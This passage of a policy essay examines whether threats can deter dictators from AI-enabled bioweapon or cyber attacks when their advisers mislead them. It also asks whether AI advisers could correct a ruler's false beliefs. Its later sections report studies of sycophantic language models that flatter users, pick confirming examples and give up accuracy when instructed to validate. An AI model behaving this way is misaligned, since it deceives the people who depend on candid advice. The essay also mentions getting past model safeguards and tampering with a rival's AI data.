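An accident differs from misuse, even when the weapon and the harm are the same. In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. Threats of retaliation could not have prevented the leak, because nobody chose to cause it. At most, a threat can make a ruler more careful about which programmes he allows, and only if he knows how dangerous they are.

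Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's role until 1992. If something similar happened with a pathogen that crossed a border, the victims would have little reason to believe it was an accident. Horowitz sees the same difficulty with autonomous weapons, because outsiders cannot tell by looking at a system how much of its behaviour a person ordered.

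Frightened officials could make this worse by hiding the accident from their ruler. He would then sincerely deny responsibility, and he might see the accusation as a pretext for an attack his enemies had already planned. If he thought the attack was coming whatever he did, a threat of retaliation would no longer give him a reason to hold back.

### Why judgment may be worse than with nuclear weapons

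Waltz's argument depends on rulers needing to know very little about nuclear weapons to be deterred by them. Most people have seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima, and governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. A ruler whose physicists lied to him could still watch film of those tests. There is no comparable film of an AI-designed pandemic or a country without electricity for months, so he has to imagine these disasters from a briefing.

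A state can't easily supply the missing demonstration of what an AI-enabled attack would do. If it shows a rival how it would break into his power grid, he can repair the weakness. Testing a pathogen on a population would itself be an attack. Without a demonstration, the ruler's own experts also have less evidence for winning an argument against a confident weapons chief.

Nuclear weapons are also less varied. Biberman counts two main types, fission and thermonuclear, while engineered pathogens could take countless forms. Each new pathogen or cyberweapon would have its own risks, so the ruler could not rely for years on what he had already learned. Only a few people would understand each weapon, and secrecy would stop them from consulting anyone else, as it kept Iraq's weapons specialists apart.

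Foreign governments may not know enough to warn a dictator either. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is about states racing to build the most powerful AI, but the difficulty of observing another state's progress applies to misuse as well. Satellites can detect data centres but not better algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A government that doesn't know what a dictator's AI programme can do will struggle to tell him which use of it would be unforgivable.

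Horowitz thinks people tend to overrate a new technology at first, trust it too little after some failures, and judge it more accurately with experience. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with only a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to trust it too much. A ruler who has seen several impressive demonstrations could easily be one of them.

Excessive distrust would have the opposite effect on deterrence. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked well. A ruler who has watched one AI project fail might refuse to rely on the next, even if his engineers are right that it would work. He would then refrain from using the weapon because he doubts it will work, whatever he thinks about retaliation.

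### Why judgment may be better

A ruler has less to gain from most catastrophic uses of AI than Saddam hoped to gain from Kuwait or Putin from Ukraine. Both men wanted territory, but a pandemic would not win a ruler any and, as Cross and Carus concluded, would serve no state's interest. If B is 2 instead of 10, the ruler refrains as long as he thinks his chance of losing power is above 2 percent. His advisers could then mislead him badly about that risk without changing his decision.

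But what a dictator gains from an attack depends on his situation. Shutting down an enemy's power grid could be valuable at the start of a war, and a ruler about to lose power might want revenge or a last chance to bargain. Saddam planned to leave an order for that moment. Low expected gains are therefore reassuring about peacetime, but much less so about the last days of a regime.

Building and testing a biological weapon could also take years, during which a scientist might defect, a foreign intelligence service might find the programme, or the ruler might hear a second opinion. Khrushchev had only days to reconsider after Kennedy announced the blockade, but that was enough time for him to back down. A cyberattack allows less time at the end, because hackers can enter a power company's network years in advance and wait, and the final order may then take only minutes to carry out.

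The need for competent staff is probably the best of these reasons. It helps explain why personalist rulers often fail to finish nuclear programmes. A regime that cannot find anyone to explain a weapon's dangers may also be unable to build the weapon. But the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme in secret, and North Korea finished its nuclear weapons and has very capable hackers.

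AI could weaken this protection by helping mediocre teams do work that once required excellent ones. In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which would include most state weapons programmes. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and nobody has shown that a government has built a better weapon with AI.

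A dictator's scientists can't rent Mythos 5 with its safeguards removed. They would have to steal it, get around the safeguards, or use an open model, which anyone can download and run without its developer watching. Open models are still weaker. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported that its best open model scored about 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, when the leading closed model scored 58. The index combines many tests and is a poor measure of skill in biology or hacking. A ruler who can wait, though, will probably be able to download an open model with abilities that only closed models have today. His team could then build weapons that none of its members understands well enough to warn him about.

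## Whether clearer threats or AI advisers can correct a ruler's beliefs

When nobody inside a weapons programme can warn the ruler, a foreign government can still tell him what would follow an attack, or he can ask an AI adviser, which has no career to protect.

### Warnings in public and in private

Officials cannot easily hide a public warning from their ruler. Such a warning mainly corrects the belief that the victim won't dare to respond, because a government that publicly forbids an act will look weak to its own voters if it then does nothing. It does little to correct the belief that nobody could trace the attack, and nothing to correct the belief that the weapon will work. It can also come too late, as Kennedy's warning about missiles in Cuba did in September 1962, or leave out the penalty, as American statements about Kuwait did in 1990.

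A public threat also makes backing down humiliating for the ruler. McDermott expects threats to make personalist rulers commit further to their course, because these rulers come to see victory as their only route to safety.

A private message lets the ruler give way without public humiliation. It can also carry evidence that no government would publish. Suppose a foreign intelligence service had intercepted documents proving who made the pathogen. An envoy who showed them to the ruler would refute his weapons chief's promise that nobody could trace it. But the ruler would then hunt for the leak, and the foreign government would probably lose its source. To avoid that, it might hold the evidence back until it was too late. The ruler could also dismiss the documents as forgeries, much as Stalin dismissed accurate warnings in 1941.

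The message also has to reach the ruler. In 1991 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, read Bush's letter to Saddam Hussein in Geneva but left it on the table. Washington published the text three days later.

### Threats to the people who would carry out the order

Western governments have sanctioned Putin's closest associates, hoping they would press him to change course. McDermott sees no sign that this worked better than sanctions on the whole country, partly because Putin doesn't seem to listen to these associates. A threat to the officers who would carry out an attack has a better chance, because it can work even if the ruler listens to nobody, as long as the officers refuse to act.

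On 17 March 2003, President George W. Bush told Iraqi soldiers not to obey any order to use weapons of mass destruction and warned them that following orders would be no defence. Iraq had no such weapons by then, so we don't know whether the soldiers would have refused to use them.

The threat works best when an attack needs many people. Suppose that four officers must each do their part, and that a foreign threat gives each an independent one-in-five chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 59 percent. If an AI agent does the work of three of them, that chance falls to 20 percent.

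Officers also have to weigh the risk of prosecution by a foreign court, which may never reach them, against the risk that the ruler will harm their children. If the ruler hears foreigners urging his officers to disobey, he may think a coup has begun. He would then see doing nothing as more dangerous, which would make him harder to deter.

### Assurances and safe exits

An assurance can deter a ruler by convincing him that he is less likely to lose power if he doesn't attack. In the earlier example of a security chief who exaggerated foreign plots, the ruler put his chance of losing power at 0.6 if he attacked and 0.25 if he didn't. This made the threat worth only 35 to him, less than the 40 he would gain by attacking, so he attacked. If the foreign government could persuade him that the second figure was 0.15, the threat would be worth 45 and he would hold back. A stronger threat would have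 the same effect only if it raised the first figure to 0.7 without also raising the second.

It is hard to convince a dictator that he will be left in power if he shows restraint. Qaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. A president also cannot commit his successors to a promise, and a dictator may expect to outlast several presidents.

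McDermott recommends offering such rulers personal safety, including a refuge if they agree to step down. Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia took refuge in Zimbabwe after he lost power in 1991, and France arranged for Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso to go to the Ivory Coast in 2014. McDermott worries that the International Criminal Court's indictment of Putin, however justified morally, makes him less likely to leave peacefully.

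A refuge can weaken deterrence, though, because it makes losing power less terrible. Suppose a ruler values an attack at 40 and losing power at a loss of 100, and his true risk of losing power is 0.6 if he attacks and 0.1 if he doesn't. Attacking adds an expected loss of 50, which is more than he gains. If a refuge halves that loss whether or not he attacks, attacking adds only 25, and he goes ahead. If the refuge is open only to a ruler who has not attacked, he expects to lose 60 by attacking and 5 by abstaining, so attacking adds 55. The offer therefore has to lapse if he attacks, and he has to know that it will.

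A ruler offered asylum also has to trust his hosts. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

### McDermott's case for status

McDermott thinks that personalist rulers often fight harder for status and personal security than for material gains, and take even greater risks to keep status they already have. On this view, Kim Jong Un may want nuclear weapons partly because they force other countries to treat North Korea as a major power. If so, showing him respect could achieve what sanctions have not. McDermott cites Nixon's visit to China, which opened the way to better relations and trade. She suggests that a grand White House dinner for Kim might achieve more than years of negotiation.

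She admits that the dinner would outrage many Americans, and that Japan and South Korea might take it as a sign of weaker support. Another objection is that it rewards threats. In 2018, the year after his weapons tests, Kim became the first North Korean ruler to meet a sitting American president. The meetings may have brought some calm, but he kept his arsenal. Another ruler could reasonably conclude that building dangerous weapons is a way to get such invitations.

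A government could avoid teaching that lesson by granting status for long restraint and withdrawing it after a threat. That doesn't always work either. Russia was a member of the G8, a group of leading industrial powers, when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and it kept Crimea after the other members suspended it.

Giving a ruler status also doesn't correct any of his false beliefs. At best, it gives him something to lose. McDermott thinks even flattery may help, but if a ruler's courtiers already tell him that the world fears him, he might take a foreign president's compliments as confirmation.

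### Defences that work whatever the ruler believes

Denial depends much less on a ruler's judgment. A vaccine protects people even if he has never heard of it, and a well-defended power grid stays on even if his hackers have told him they will shut it down.

In Ukraine, for example, cyber defences stopped an attack on the power grid but did not deter the attackers. In December 2015, hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for several hours. In April 2022 they tried again with a program meant to shut down substations. Ukrainian specialists stopped it with help from foreign companies, and officials said about two million people would otherwise have lost power. Later that year, Russia attacked the power stations with missiles.

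Denial can prevent the attempt as well, but only if the ruler believes it will work. In the earlier pathogen example, the weapon had an even chance of working and success was worth 20, so the expected gain was 10. If a vaccine cuts the chance of success to 0.1, the expected gain falls to 2. But the ruler will lower his own estimate only if he knows about the vaccine and thinks it will work, and his weapons chief has a strong incentive to tell him that the new pathogen evades it.

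Governments can safely advertise some defences. The United States, for example, says publicly that it holds enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country. Governments can say less about how they protect a power grid, because the details would help an attacker, so a ruler may underrate defences like these.

Limits on access depend least on what a ruler believes. Whatever his advisers tell him, he can't run a model without its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Restrictions on advanced chips also limit the systems he can train or run. Neither barrier is complete, since smugglers move chips and nobody can recall stolen or openly published weights. A shortage of chips could also lead officials to hide a programme's failures from the ruler, as Iraqi officials hid their broken trucks. He might then order an attack with a weapon that barely worked. Fewer people would die than if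 it had worked well, but he would still have started a conflict he might not survive.

### What a regime's own AI would learn from

Stopping an attack is different from correcting the belief behind it. Farrell and colleagues expect AI to reinforce a ruler's false beliefs, although some people hope it could correct them by providing information that officials withhold. Officials whose careers depend on a number will falsify it. A machine-learning system trained on the false number will reproduce the error and make it seem objective, and policies based on its output will produce more data of the same kind. Democracies have this problem too, but people harmed by a biased system can point out the error in public, which fewer people can do under an autocrat.

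One of their examples is Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he said relied on big data and AI. Some officials met their targets by moving villagers into city flats, where the villagers fell back into poverty. On foreign policy, Farrell and colleagues warn that AI could amplify nationalist biases and so strengthen factions that favour conquest, but they give no example of this happening. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) later described the article's arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to the political scientist Eddie Yang for evidence.

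According to Farrell, Yang's paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" describes a study in which Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity. Training AI on more censored posts barely improved its ability to spot sensitive ones, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

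In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls the shortage of honest data an "authoritarian data problem". The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) thinks foreign data can only partly solve it, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, he notes that Chinese platforms still need human censors for ambiguous cases.

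An AI adviser that read American newspapers would largely avoid this problem and have fairly good evidence about whether the United States would respond to an attack. Its evidence about the ruler's own weapon would be much worse, because it would depend on test reports written by the same frightened engineers. It could therefore do more to correct the ruler's belief that nobody will retaliate than his belief that the weapon will work or will spare his own people.

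Yang and a colleague warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda in autocracies can also influence AI that companies build in democracies. A ruler who consulted a foreign model might therefore occasionally receive answers shaped by his own propaganda.

### Models that agree with their users

Even a language model with good data may give its user the answers he wants to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It probably arises partly because companies train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

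Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When given posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. In a live experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. In a separate experiment, it made no significant difference whether people thought the flattery came from a machine or a person.

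A model can mislead someone in this way without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but someone might easily guess that they had to rise by two. After each guess, an AI system supplied another sequence that fitted the rule. When it picked these sequences at random, 29.5 percent of people found the rule, compared with 5.9 percent when an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 chose them. On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by 5 points in the GPT-5.1 group and fell by 57 in the random group.

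Batista and Griffiths explain this with Bayes's rule. When someone tells the system his hypothesis, it gives him examples chosen to fit that hypothesis. If he treats them as a fair sample, he becomes more confident with each one, although they contain no new information about whether he is right.

Suppose a ruler thinks his neighbour's ally is equally likely to be timid or firm. A timid ally would stay out of 70 percent of crises and a firm one out of 40 percent. He tells his AI adviser that he suspects the ally is timid, and it gives him five true cases in which the ally stayed out. If he takes these for a random sample, his estimate of the chance that the ally is timid should rise from 50 to 94 percent. A random sample might have contained two such cases and three in which the ally fought, which would have lowered his estimate from 50 to 28 percent.

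United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model in which a perfectly rational user can become increasingly confident in a false belief. The ruler could protect himself by asking the system to list every crisis instead of giving examples, but he would first have to suspect that it was choosing cases to suit him.

The number puzzle was abstract and nobody's pride depended on it, whereas politics is closer to a ruler's concerns. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly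 biased.

### Evidence that an agreeable model can still help

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided without any chat.

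The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone, and did somewhat better on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not make people more extreme than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further towards their initial leanings.

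These results conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary AI with none. An agreeable adviser can be worse than a critical one and still be better than no adviser. A ruler's alternative to a chatbot is usually ministers who are afraid to contradict him. If a chatbot gives 63 percent more arguments for his plan than against it, nearly two in five of its arguments are still against the plan, which may be more opposition than he hears from his ministers.

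But the participants had only just formed their opinions and could drop them without losing anything. A ruler who has insisted for twenty years that his neighbour is not a real country has much more to lose by changing his mind. Saddam's reaction to Schwarzkopf's memoirs suggests that such a ruler may keep his beliefs even after reading evidence against them.

### The case for an adviser without a family

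An AI adviser might also free a ruler from the trade-off between loyalty and competence. It has no children to protect or post to lose, and no rival can promise it a ministry, so it could be able without being likely to join a plot. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* makes the related point that AI surveillance helps autocrats who can't be sure their agents are loyal.

An AI adviser could also read and summarise thousands of foreign articles, speeches and court records overnight. The ruler could ask it whether an ally would fight, and his ministers wouldn't see that he had doubts. Even a ruler as secretive as Saddam was before he invaded Kuwait could have used such a system without revealing his plan.

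Foreign sources are sometimes wrong. An AI summary of Western expert opinion in February 2022 would have repeated the mistaken prediction that Kyiv would fall quickly. But it would probably also have included a warning to expect a long insurgency, which Putin seems to have needed more than an accurate forecast about Kyiv.

An AI adviser may still mislead a ruler because he can punish the people who run it and their families. These people choose which documents it can read and write its instructions. If it told the ruler that his war would fail, they would have to explain why. They could avoid this without falsifying anything by telling it to be supportive.

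*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how much such instructions can change a model's accuracy. A simulated user repeatedly pressed GPT-5.4-mini to accept wrong answers, and only the model's written instructions varied. The model was right 81.9 percent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6 percent with no special instructions, and 8.7 percent when told to agree and validate. A nervous official could cause most of that drop in a few minutes by writing a paragraph of instructions.

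### Whether a ruler would keep a candid system

Naveed and Fain also had about 400 people each use one version of the model to discuss policy or get help with emails. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was instructed to be polite. They liked the openly flattering versions no better than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy made people enjoy the chatbot less. So a ruler may never have to ask for flattery, because an ordinary model may already agree with him about as much as he likes, and a more candid one would seem rude to him.

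The participants in these studies were members of the public, and nobody had spent decades deferring to them. A dictator might tolerate contradiction less well than they did, or he might value it more because he has much more to lose from a mistake.

Autocrats sometimes allow candour in private. Farrell notes that such regimes run opinion polls for officials while keeping the results from the public. A ruler could similarly censor the chatbots his subjects use and keep an honest one for himself. But despite private polling, the FSB reportedly gave the Kremlin an optimistic forecast before the invasion of Ukraine. To benefit from an honest chatbot, the ruler would have to question it himself and keep doing so after it gave answers he disliked.

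He might also distrust it because of where it came from. If an American model told Kim that the United States would destroy his regime after a biological attack, he could suspect that its makers had built in the threat. He would not have that suspicion about a model built by his own engineers, but they would have good reason to make it tell him what he wanted to hear. Foreign governments could deepen his distrust by tampering with what his systems read. Farrell and colleagues advise against exploiting an autocracy's information problems this way, because its bad decisions could hurt everyone. A government trying to deter him would also, by tampering, damage a source that might confirm its warnings.

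A ruler is more likely to accept frank advice about his subordinates than about himself. Because he already suspects them of lying, he may welcome a system that compares a general's report with satellite images, fuel records and test data. Such a system might have caught Iraq's painted trucks. It could also show him that a weapon had failed its tests, which would lower his hopes for an attack even if he believed no foreign threat. His engineers would soon learn which records the system checked and start falsifying them, though it takes more skill to fake a whole set of consistent records than to disguise a truck.
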